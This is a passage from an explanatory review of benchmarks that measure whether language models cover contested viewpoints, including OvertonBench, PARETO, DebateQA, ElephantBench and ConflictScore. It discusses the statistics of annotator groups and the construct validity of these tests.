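Prabhakaran and colleagues applied the method to DICES-350 and to 4,554 social media posts that about 4,300 people rated for offensiveness. Some groups judged significantly differently from everyone else, but which groups did so depended on the task. Earlier studies they cite show the same pattern. Racial groups differed systematically in how they judged the sentiment of a text, but men and women did not. In ratings of chatbot safety, neither race nor gender alone made a substantial difference, but combinations of the two did. The divisions found in safety ratings therefore may not appear when people judge whether a question is contested.

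### Small groups and many comparisons

If combinations of characteristics matter, the groups quickly become small. Five ethnic groups, two genders and three age groups make 30 combinations, so a panel of 104 would have fewer than four people in each on average. A large number of judgements can hide this problem. Twenty people who each rate 350 conversations produce 7,000 judgements. If these were independent and half of them were "unsafe", the standard error of the group's rate would be 0.6 percentage points. But if individual members' rates vary with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is at least 15 ÷ √20, or about 3.4 points.

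A multilevel model handles this by estimating several sources of variation at once. For contestedness labels, it could have this form:

log-odds of "contested" = overall level + question + annotator + group + group × question

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "contested" to the probability of "settled". The question term allows for some questions being more contested than others, the annotator term for some people using the label more freely, and the group term for a tendency that members of a group share. The last term captures group differences that appear only on particular questions, which are probably the most important kind here. For example, one group might call climate change contested and gun control settled while another does the reverse, even if both use "contested" equally often overall.

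Such a model also pulls estimates for small groups towards the overall average, because extreme results from a few people are often due to chance. In a simplified version that ignores the log-odds scale, the adjustment is:

adjusted difference = observed difference × *G* ÷ (*G* + *A* ÷ *n*)

*G* is the variance between groups' true rates, *A* is the variance between annotators within a group, and *n* is the number of annotators in the group. Suppose the standard deviations are 5 points between groups and 15 points between annotators, so that *G* = 25 and *A* = 225. If a group of 100 annotators says "contested" 12 points more often than average, the model's estimate of the difference is 11 points, but only about 4 points if the group has five annotators.

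This protects against false alarms, but it also makes a small group that really is unusual look more ordinary than it is. The only good remedy is to recruit more of its members. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 60% and 50% on a single question.

Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false positive. With 20 independent tests and no real differences, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore report which results are significant before and after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.60. The correction compares the smallest with 0.01, the next with 0.02, and so on up to 0.05. It keeps every result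 up to the last one that meets its cutoff, which here means the first two. Without the correction, four of the five would count as significant.

### How much does a demographic category predict?

A real difference between groups can be useless for predicting what an individual thinks. Suppose 60% of women and 50% of men would call a question contested, and a panel has equal numbers of each. Someone who guessed "contested" for every annotator would be right 55% of the time. Knowing each annotator's gender wouldn't improve on that, because "contested" would still be the best guess for women and as good as "not contested" for men.

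Two recent studies of how people rate AI responses also suggest that demographic categories are weak predictors. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate responses on disputed political issues. In a regression, the effects of age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment were generally small and almost always statistically indistinguishable from zero. People's positions on the issue mattered far more. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of a response written from the conservative side averaged 0.74 among people who took that side and 0.48 among people who took the liberal side.

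The regression probably understates the role of demographics somewhat. It controls for which side each person took, and background may influence that choice. It also estimates one effect per category across all issues, so it would miss a group that reacted differently only to, say, immigration.

The other study is *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, in which Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could predict how well a person would feel a response represented their view, on a scale from 1 to 5. In a pilot with 250 ratings, they gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro different information about each person:

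| Information about the person | Exact rating predicted | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation | 22% | 1.38 |
| Their written answer to the question | 35% | 1.05 |
| Their ratings of seven other responses to the question | 59% | 0.59 |

Given only demographic information, Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as picking one of the five ratings at random. Three other models made smaller errors from demographics, but all three improved when they were given the person's other ratings instead. A statistical model fitted to the same data might predict ratings from demographics better than these models did. Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite *Value Profiles* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which found that short descriptions of people's values predict their ratings better than demographics do.

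Reporting results by demographic group is still useful for checking whether a model serves some people worse than others, or whether a panel's make-up has affected its labels. But a panel diverse in age, sex and ethnicity may not be diverse in opinion. To find out whether a response treats each view fairly, researchers would do better to group people by what they think, as both of these studies did.

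### Grouping people by their views

Poole-Dayan and colleagues built OvertonBench to measure Overton pluralism, the aim that a response should include every reasonable answer to a question. They recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. The benchmark has 60 questions, of which 15 are political and 45 concern everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. Each participant answered three of them, so about 60 people took part per question. For each question, they did three things:

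- They wrote a short answer giving their own view.
- They rated responses from eight AI models on how far each represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully").
- They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements that other participants had written.

An algorithm adapted from Polis, a platform for public consultation, codes votes as 1, −1 and 0 and groups participants who voted alike. It compares two people only on statements both voted on. It starts new groups for outliers and merges groups that are very similar, so the number of groups doesn't have to be set in advance. The researchers tried a range of settings for each question and kept the one that separated the groups best.

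Grouping participants by their votes avoids forcing them into categories such as liberal and conservative, or relying on a language model to decide whose views are alike. Participants approved of 85% of statements from their own group and disapproved of 6%. For statements from other groups, they approved of 49% and disapproved of 38%. This is weaker evidence that the groups are real than Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who call it strong, take it to be, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes and would have produced some gap in any case.

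A response represents a viewpoint if the people in that group give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. The score for one question is then:

coverage = viewpoints represented ÷ viewpoints found

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. This gives a viewpoint held by three people as much weight as one held by 30. A weighted version adds up the share of participants who hold each viewpoint the response represents.

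One question was whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad Second Amendment rights. The algorithm found six viewpoints. About 61% of participants wanted stricter laws to reduce violence, and about 5% accepted the need for regulation but affirmed gun rights.

| Viewpoints represented | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter laws and the mixed position | 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33 | about 0.66 |
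| Stricter laws only | 1 ÷ 6 = 0.17 | about 0.61 |
| All except stricter laws | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 | about 0.39 |

The first row matches the scores of OpenAI's o4-mini. The other seven models scored zero on this question, but some people may still have felt represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues formally define a viewpoint as covered if a majority of its holders feel represented, but the rule they apply in practice can be stricter. If six members of a group rate a response 5 and four rate it 2, the group counts as uncovered because its average is 3.8, even though most members feel fully represented.

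Very small groups are a more serious problem. On the question about gay conversion therapy, the algorithm divided 61 participants into 13 viewpoint groups, and the published scores imply that at least 11 of these had only one member. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.15 on this question and o4-mini scored 0.38, a gap that amounts to three people. The weighted scores, 0.82 and 0.87, are much closer. Some of these single participants may hold rare but coherent views, while others may have voted carelessly or on statements that few other people saw.

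### What the coverage scores show

The eight models, all from 2024 or 2025, had average scores ranging from 0.350 for Google's Gemma 3-27B to 0.417 for DeepSeek V3, after adjustment for differences between questions (the study's summary gives 0.35 to 0.41). Counting a viewpoint as covered whenever any of the eight models represented it would raise the score only to 0.69. A perfect score of 1 may not be achievable, since one response would have to satisfy every group, including groups with only one member.

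A response that represented only the largest group on each question would get a weighted score of 0.52. Only DeepSeek V3 scored higher, with 0.53. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people in large groups may differ more in how well they think a response represents their shared view, which would make an average rating of 4 harder to reach.

The overall scores are too close to support much of a ranking. Only Gemma's unweighted score differed significantly from the average of the eight models (p = 0.016). That difference would not remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for eight comparisons, which would require the smallest p-value to be about 0.006 or less. The order also depends on the threshold. When Poole-Dayan and colleagues lowered it from 4 to values between 3.6 and 3.9, the top three models stayed the same, but typically about five of the 28 pairs of models swapped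 places.

Splitting the results by type of question reveals larger differences. The table shows weighted scores:

| Model | 15 political questions | 45 everyday questions | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Of the eight models, o4-mini was the best on political questions and the worst on everyday ones. DeepSeek V3 led on the everyday questions, and both models' leads are large enough to hold after the correction. A developer who looked only at the overall score would choose DeepSeek V3, even for a service that mainly answers political questions.

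### Replacing participants with a language model

Repeating a study of this size for every new model would be expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge on the 15 political questions. They gave the judge a participant's written answer and ratings of seven responses, and had it predict the participant's rating of the eighth. Its average error was 0.66 points, only slightly lower than the 0.70 from averaging the participant's other seven ratings and rounding.

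Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. Poole-Dayan and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.88, but they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time with the judge's predictions. The other seven models kept their human scores, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. The main reason for the low correlation is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without that model, the correlation rises from 0.26 to about 0.68.

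The study recommends using the judge as a cheap first filter and testing the remaining candidates on people. This is still somewhat risky, because only one of the judge's top two models was also in the human top two. The judge also scored three newer models that had no human ratings, giving 0.35 to Grok-4, 0.33 to GPT-5.1 and 0.19 to Gemini 3 Pro. Given the mistake with Claude, these scores are best treated as provisional.

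Poole-Dayan and colleagues also checked whether the judge was less accurate for some groups of participants. They found no significant differences by sex or ethnicity. The difference by political party was significant (p = 0.004), but party explained only about 0.15% of the variation in the size of the judge's errors. With thousands of ratings, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so results by group should always include the size of the difference.

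### Approval from both sides

OvertonBench counts how many groups feel represented. Another approach is to check whether opposing sides approve of the same response. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) bases this idea on Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. Under that policy, editors try to write articles that all the main parties to a dispute accept as a fair account of their views.

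Stray proposed that, by default, a model should give the response with "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that it fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage should be the same on both sides. Stray rejected two simpler definitions of neutrality. A model trained never to change anyone's political opinions would have to hide good arguments from people who might find them convincing. A model that stated only facts could still mislead people by choosing them selectively.

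Stray and colleagues turned the proposal into a formal definition. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the approval scores of a response on the two sides. A response is on the Pareto frontier if no other response has higher approval on one side without having lower approval on the other. The most neutral response is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

gap = |*s*₁ − *s*₂|

Without the frontier, a useless response could count as neutral. A refusal that scores 0.2 on both sides has no gap between them, but a response that scores 0.6 on both is better.

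To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 US policy issues that depend mainly on values, such as abortion, carbon taxes and the death penalty. They adapted ten questions per issue from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to strongly charged on either side. Five models from 2025 and early 2026 answered every question in their default style. GPT-5.4 also wrote one response for each side and a balanced response. The balanced response gave each side a paragraph of the same length and ended by describing the trade-offs without picking a side.

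Each of the 7,434 participants stated a position on four issues and read one response per issue. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each response, including "I approve of this AI response", for a total of 208,152 ratings. On average, fewer than 19 people read each of the 1,600 responses, so the results are more reliable for types of response than for individual ones. Stray and colleagues released the data as PARETO.

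| Response | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side | On the frontier | Most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% of issues | 60% of issues |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
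| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |

On average, approval of Grok's default responses was as even between liberals and conservatives as approval of the balanced ones, but both sides liked the defaults less. Liberals liked the other four models' defaults more than conservatives did. The direction varied by issue, and most defaults did better with conservatives on school vouchers and on First Amendment protection for hate speech. Charged questions led to significantly lower approval than neutral ones, so a test that uses only neutral wording could make models look better than they would in ordinary use.

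Average approval was only 0.06 lower on each side when people got a balanced response instead of one that took their side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin".

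How far ratings drop from a one-sided response to a balanced one also depends on what researchers ask. Stray had originally stressed that researchers should ask people whether a response fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the text they want. The main results use the broader statement about approval. When participants judged whether a response was fair, the drop was no more than 2% on average.

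Stray and colleagues conclude that broad approval is possible, because every issue had a type of response that scored above 0.60 on both sides. These scores are averages, not percentages of people who approved. A score of 0.60 equals 3.4 on the original 1 to 5 scale, between "neither agree nor disagree" and "agree". OvertonBench's threshold of 4 equals 0.75, which no type of response reached on both sides when averaged over the issues. The two studies asked different questions, so their scales aren't interchangeable, but their different thresholds may partly explain why OvertonBench found poor coverage while Stray and colleagues found broad approval.

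### What each measure rewards

Both studies included the same gun-control question. OvertonBench found six viewpoints in participants' votes, whereas PARETO asked people to choose one of two sides. Someone who favours background checks but opposes any ban on particular weapons might belong to a separate group in OvertonBench but would have to pick a side in PARETO. If a response ignored that position, OvertonBench could record the omission, but in PARETO it would appear only as slightly lower approval on one or both sides.

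| Change to a response | Effect on OvertonScore | Effect on balanced approval |
|---|---|---|
| It adds a small group's view | Rises if that group's average reaches 4 | May fall if other readers dislike the addition or the extra length |
| It improves the case for one side only | None if that side's average was already 4 or more | May become less balanced |
| It gives both main sides a short, fair summary | Stays low if there are many other viewpoints | Likely to be high |

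OvertonBench measures coverage through people's ratings, so adding a perspective to a response could lower its OvertonScore if existing groups then feel less well represented and their average ratings drop below 4. Stray and colleagues say that the score always improves as a response includes more perspectives, while their own measure captures the trade-offs. Their claim about the OvertonScore is true of coverage as an abstract definition, but not necessarily of the score as OvertonBench measures it.

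A response can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their political results with an earlier study in which people judged how far responses favoured Democrats or Republicans. People tended to judge models with higher coverage as more slanted (correlation −0.41). With only seven models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance, so it is not good evidence that developers have to choose between the two goals.

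Balanced approval suits a developer who wants a service that both sides will trust, and coverage suits one worried about leaving out minority views. Neither directly measures whether a response acknowledges the dispute, because participants said whether it represented them or whether they approved of it, but not whether it told them that the question was disputed. A response that presented stricter gun laws as the only sensible policy could satisfy the 61% who hold that view, and so score 0.61 on weighted coverage without mentioning that anyone disagrees.

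## How do current tests score whether a model acknowledges a dispute?

Researchers have counted different things as acknowledgement. They have looked for a stock phrase at the start of a response, asked a language model to judge whether the response mentions a debate, checked whether the response gives both of two conflicting facts, and compared responses to a pair of opposing prompts. A model can therefore do well on one test and badly on another without behaving any differently. Many published scores are for models that developers have since replaced.

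### Counting a phrase

Sun and colleagues gave five models the 2,281 questions that *DELPHI* labels highly controversial, with no further instructions. Many responses opened with "As an AI language model", which they treated as acknowledgement because it reminds users of the system's limitations. The acknowledgement rate is the share of responses that begin with this phrase. They also reported a comprehensiveness rate, the share of responses that an LLM judge considered to contain diverse and opposing views.

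| Model (2023) | Opens with the phrase | Judged comprehensive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | 99.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Falcon 40B | 42.2% | 58.9% |
| Falcon 7B | 25.9% | 33.3% |
| Dolly | 0% | 17.0% |

GPT-4 used the phrase much less often than GPT-3.5, yet nearly all its responses presented opposing views. How often a model uses the phrase probably reflects how developers trained it more than how it handles controversy. The Falcon models' training data included ChatGPT conversations, in which the phrase was common. Dolly never used the phrase, and its training data included no OpenAI output.

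The comprehensiveness rate is closer to what a user would care about, but the judge was one of the OpenAI models being tested. Sun and colleagues described both measures as tentative.

### Asking a judge whether the response mentions a debate

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEBATEQA*, replaced the phrase with an LLM judge. They started with *DELPHI*'s 2,281 controversial questions and added 434 from ConflictingQA, a collection of questions on which web pages disagree, and 1,758 from websites, mostly lists of debate topics. Removing duplicates left 3,216 questions, about half of them from *DELPHI*, so any labelling errors near *DELPHI*'s cutoff could carry over to *DEBATEQA*.

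They then searched for web pages on each question and had GPT-4 extract the points of view in them. They dropped questions with fewer than three suitable pages or fewer than three points of view, which left 2,941. This is some evidence that each question has several answers, though GPT-4 could find three points of view on questions that few people would call controversial.

The Dispute Awareness score is the share of a model's responses that explicitly state that the question is debatable or controversial. A judge reads each question and response, and returns 1 if the response includes such a statement and 0 if it doesn't. The judge must ignore whether the response is accurate or well written. Its instructions include five worked examples, among them a response that gets a 1 for calling animal research "a highly debated topic" and one that gets a 0 because it argues against replacing physical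 education with coding classes without mentioning any debate.

### Predicting the reference answers

The other score, Perspective Diversity, measures how much of the debate a response covers. GPT-4 used the web pages to write a "partial answer" arguing for each point of view. For the question of whether birth order influences personality, one partial answer is that birth order has no lasting effect on broad traits, and another is that firstborns score higher on intelligence tests. Three annotators checked the partial answers, and Xu and colleagues removed 767 that at least two annotators considered substandard. That left 10,873, or about 3.7 per question.

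To score a response, a small language model reads it, followed by the instruction "Please restate." Xu and colleagues then measure how well the small model predicts each partial answer, using a quantity called perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the small model gives to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in the partial answer. If it gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A partial answer is easier to predict when the response already makes its argument, which lowers the perplexity, so lower scores are better.

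Suppose a question has two partial answers. A response that argues only for the first might give perplexities of 2 and 8, while one that covers both briefly might give 3 and 3. The second response scores better because its average perplexity is lower, at 3 rather than 5.

The published formula adds up the perplexities, but the published scores can't be sums. Perplexity is never below 1 and questions have about 3.7 partial answers on average, so the average sum would be at least about 3.7, whereas GPT-4o's score is 3.07. The scores are presumably averages, which are also easier to compare between questions with different numbers of partial answers.

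Xu and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 or earlier on 1,000 of the questions. The table shows six of these models. Phi-3 medium judged Dispute Awareness, and Qwen2 0.5B predicted the partial answers.

| Model | Dispute Awareness | Perspective Diversity (lower is better) | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.2% | 3.07 | 434 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.5% | 3.09 | 432 |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.7% | 4.09 | 252 |
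| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.6% | 4.63 | 199 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 79.2% | 6.56 | 72 |
| Phi-3 mini | 71.6% | 4.82 | 218 |

Response length explains part of these differences. When Xu and colleagues asked for responses of particular lengths, longer ones did better on both scores, and GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet narrowed.

Scores also depend on the instructions. The main test's prompt told models only to answer the question. On a sample of 200 questions, Xu and colleagues tried a detailed prompt that called the question debatable and asked for a balanced introduction and several viewpoints. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's Dispute Awareness rose from 86.5% to 98%, and Phi-3 mini's from 76.5% to 96%. The main scores therefore describe what models do by default, and most of the models could acknowledge disputes far more often when asked.

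### Do people agree with DebateQA's scores?

To check the Perspective Diversity metric, three annotators compared pairs of responses from five models to 100 questions. The metric's rankings had a correlation of about 0.82 with theirs, compared with 0.71 when GPT-4o graded the responses and 0.40 when it counted the viewpoints. This is good agreement, but besides judging diversity, the annotators were told to favour responses that flagged the controversy and supported each view with specific evidence. Longer responses have more room for both, so length may account for some of the agreement.

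For Dispute Awareness, three of the researchers labelled whether responses acknowledged a debate, with substantial agreement (a kappa of 0.79). They reported accuracy and several other statistics for each judge. Together, these statistics imply that the researchers saw acknowledgement in 76% of the responses. The two right-hand columns of this table are also derived from them.

| Method | Accuracy | Credit given when people saw acknowledgement | Credit given when people saw none |
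|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 medium as judge | 80% | 87% | 42% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as judge | 74% | 93% | 88% |
| *DELPHI*'s phrase | 22% | 3% | 17% |
| Crediting every response | 76% | 100% | 100% |

The phrase had almost disappeared from these later models' responses, and where it did appear, people usually saw no acknowledgement. Both LLM judges are far more accurate, but accuracy alone is misleading when most responses acknowledge the debate, because a rule that credits every response would also be right most of the time. Qwen2 1.5B is slightly less accurate than that rule. Phi-3 medium is clearly more accurate, but it still credits about two in five of the responses that people thought should get no credit. Such errors inflate the scores of models that rarely acknowledge disputes.

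Xu and colleagues used both judges to score the 12 models. The scores from Phi-3 medium deserve more weight, but even those aren't precise enough to distinguish models as close as GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are 0.7 points apart. A current frontier model would probably be a much better judge than either judge used here.

### Recalling both versions of a fact

Sources also conflict over dates, prices and death tolls. Researchers can find these conflicts by comparing sources, without asking annotators how the public would react. Fane and Surdeanu (2026) built a benchmark from 1,139 disputed claims in Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built the 1,094 questions of ElephantBench from conflicts they found on ordinary web pages.

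Pan and colleagues started with pages that developers usually filter out of training data, because models are less likely to have seen the facts on these pages often. A language model searched for pairs of pages that gave incompatible values for the same fact, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote questions about them. A model with web search then looked for independent support for each value, and human reviewers made the final check. Of the 8,254 candidate questions, 1,094 remained after these checks.

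Models answer from memory, and GPT-5.6 Sol judges each response:

- **Complete recall:** the response gives both values and no wrong one.
- **Partial recall:** it gives one of the two values and no wrong one.
- **Failed recall:** it gives neither value, or endorses a wrong one.

The table shows results for six of the 32 models tested.

| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52% | 45% | 2% |
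| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 47% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 47% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44% | 50% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 2% | 17% | 81% |

The strongest models almost always gave at least one of the two conflicting values, but gave both only about half the time. The top three are too close to rank with confidence, partly because the 1,094 questions come from only 402 underlying conflicts. The judge model is more reliable than DebateQA's. Its grades matched human annotators' for 90% to 93% of responses from four leading models, although it also wrote the questions and was one of the models tested.

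ElephantBench measures whether a model can recall a second account when asked to. The prompt tells every model to state all the values it remembers and to note that sources disagree. The judge then gives full marks for naming both values, whether or not the response mentions a disagreement. The scores therefore don't show how often models volunteer that a fact is disputed.

Models may omit the second account partly because they never learned it well. Pan and colleagues counted how many pages in a large web collection supported each value. Complete recall was about 15 percentage points higher when support for the less common value was one standard deviation higher. But some models have learned more than their answers include without reasoning, since turning it on raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall by 14 points. Reasoning can also have the opposite effect in small models. Qwen3.5-4B gave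 both reported dates for Marilyn Monroe's death without reasoning, but with it the model gave only one and denied that reputable sources reported another.

Many of these conflicts are not disputes in the ordinary sense. One question asks for Mother Teresa's date of birth, which web pages give as either 26 or 27 August 1910. Models that gave both dates typically explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th, which resolves the conflict. Another question asks how many New Zealand MPs voted for a marriage bill at its first reading. News reports gave both 78 and 80 because the tally was corrected, and no model mentioned both. Giving only the corrected number might be the better answer for most users, but it earns only partial credit on ElephantBench.

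### Checking claims against conflicting documents

When a chatbot searches the web before answering, the documents it finds may contradict one another. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how far a response reflects those contradictions. A language model splits the response into simple claims. It then labels every document as supporting each claim, contradicting it or being irrelevant to it. There are two scores, and lower is better for both:

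- **ConflictScore-Count** is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts.
- **ConflictScore-Ratio** is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that either support or contradict the claim, averaged over all claims.

If four of a response's six claims have documents on both sides, the count score is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. If three documents support a claim and one contradicts it, that claim contributes 0.25 to the average for the ratio score.

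The method rewards acknowledgement by counting a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of it. Suppose two documents recommend vaccination for everyone and two describe people who should avoid it for medical reasons. Two documents support the claim "Everyone should get vaccinated" and two oppose it. All four support at least part of the claim "Vaccination is recommended for most people, but not for some with severe allergies", so the method doesn't count that claim as conflicting.

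Liu and colleagues tested the labelling step on 2,293 examples from existing datasets, some with genuine disagreements and others with false passages that researchers had planted. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, this step correctly identified whether a claim had conflicting evidence 93% of the time. They examined 50 of the errors and blamed 28 on the datasets' labels.

They then gave three models conflicting documents and asked for a three-paragraph report. The 100 topics came from ConflictingQA, which was also a source of questions for DebateQA. One version of the prompt didn't mention conflict, one contained an instruction to hedge where appropriate, and one contained detailed rules for attributing claims and noting disagreements. The table shows the count scores.

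| Model | No mention of conflict | Asked to hedge | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

About half of the claims remained in conflict regardless of the instructions. The models may have largely failed to acknowledge disagreement when asked, but the scoring may also have missed cases where they did. Liu and colleagues point out that a careful report might say "A reports X" in one sentence and "B reports Y" in the next. The method treats these as separate claims and counts both as conflicting, even though the report is balanced. Conversely, a report that gave only background facts and never mentioned the dispute could get a perfect score of 0.

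ConflictScore also gives every document equal weight, so a conspiracy website counts as much as a medical authority. Liu and colleagues told models about conflicts in their evidence and let them revise their answers to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Accuracy improved for all four models, from 84.9% to 89.0% in the best case. But one model first answered correctly that only importing and selling chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, then changed its answer because several documents contained the false claim that chewing it is illegal too.

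### Comparing responses to opposing prompts

AI developers have published tests of political bias that include acknowledgement as one of several measures. In November 2025 Anthropic released a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 political topics. The prompts in a pair ask for similar help from opposite political sides, such as arguments for a Democratic policy and for the Republican alternative. An LLM judge scores three things:

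- **Even-handedness:** whether the model helps both sides equally well.
- **Opposing perspectives:** whether a response acknowledges the other side, for instance through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost the same for even-handedness (95% and 94%), but Opus 4.1 mentioned opposing perspectives far more often (46% versus 28%). A low score for opposing perspectives is not necessarily a fault, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want counterarguments.

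Researchers who compare paired responses don't have to decide what a perfect response to either prompt would contain, as they would with a fixed answer key. They still have to choose the topics. If the evidence strongly favours one side of a pair, a model that supports both sides equally strongly would earn a high score by creating a false balance.

OpenAI's evaluation, published in October 2025, has about 500 prompts, some neutral and others politically charged. An LLM judge scores responses for five kinds of bias:

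- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- escalating the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several are relevant
- refusing to engage without good reason

Of the five kinds of bias OpenAI measures, only one-sided coverage is close to a failure to acknowledge a dispute. OpenAI reported about 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, but that figure combines all five measures, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from covering more than one side.

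### Rewarding a consistent stance

*VAL-Bench* (2025) uses paired prompts to test whether a model's stance is consistent. Its roughly 115,000 pairs are designed to draw out opposing stances on controversial issues described in Wikipedia. An LLM judge checks whether a model takes the same stance in both responses or stays neutral in both. Consistency ranged from about 10% to 80%, and only Claude models reached high levels. The concern behind the test is that if a model's stance depends on the wording of a question, its users' beliefs might too.

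A model can get full marks for consistency on *VAL-Bench* without acknowledging a dispute, as long as it always takes the same side. A model that writes an equally persuasive essay for whichever side the user requests could look inconsistent on *VAL-Bench*, even though it would do well on Anthropic's even-handedness score.

The table applies three of the scoring rules to possible responses to "Should countries phase out nuclear power?". For the consistency column, assume the model also answers a prompt written from the other side.

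| Behaviour | *DELPHI*'s phrase | Dispute Awareness | *VAL-Bench* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "As an AI language model, I have no opinion" both times | Credit | No credit | Credit |
| Argues against a phase-out both times | No credit | No credit | Credit |
| Says that people disagree and summarises both sides each time | No credit | Credit | Credit |
| Sides with whoever is asking, but adds that the issue is debated | No credit | Credit | No credit |

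The model in the last row tells users about the debate but also tells each one they are right. Dispute Awareness can't detect this because the judge sees one response at a time. Only the third row describes what most people would want from a neutral assistant, and neither Dispute Awareness nor consistency alone distinguishes it from all the other rows.

In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) asks models to choose between two positions on a five-point scale. The dataset covers narrow policy issues on which people in the same political camp often disagree and reasonable people could take either side. One example is nuclear power, which France still relies on, though Germany has closed its nuclear plants. Another is sex work, which is legal and regulated in New Zealand, but Sweden criminalises buying it.

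Nikolaev found that both large and small models rarely declared themselves neutral. Their answers were often incoherent, but the stances they did take were remarkably similar. People who rely on several chatbots for advice may therefore hear the same side of an open policy question from all of them.

These answers are limited evidence of whether a model acknowledges a dispute, because the scale lets it favour one position or indicate indifference but not explain that both positions have serious supporters. A model that picks a side might still describe the dispute fairly if a user asked about it in conversation, and a model that picks the midpoint has not acknowledged that the question is disputed.

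## Do these tests measure appropriate acknowledgement?

The same response can earn full credit on one of these tests and lose points on another, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the concept it is said to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) illustrates it with software that US healthcare providers used to find the patients who most needed extra care. The software used each patient's predicted future costs as a measure of need. Even perfect predictions would have measured need poorly, because patients with poor access to care had cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected were Black.

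Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree and distinguish seven aspects of it. These four are the most useful for judging tests of acknowledgement:

- **Content validity:** whether the score covers the whole concept and nothing else.
- **Convergent validity:** whether it agrees with other sound measures of the same concept.
- **Discriminant validity:** whether it is free of unrelated influences, such as the length of a response.
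- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people use the scores.

Weak validity is common in AI research. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were for concepts with competing definitions or no clear one. Only 53% offered evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The experts also had trouble agreeing, with chance-corrected agreement averaging 0.52 on 46 articles that two of them reviewed.

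"Appropriate acknowledgement" also has competing definitions. Jacobs and Wallach think researchers can still measure such concepts if they state which definition they use. One team could adopt the epistemic criterion and another could count public disagreement, and both tests could be valid. But their scores would not be comparable, and neither team could claim to measure acknowledgement in general.

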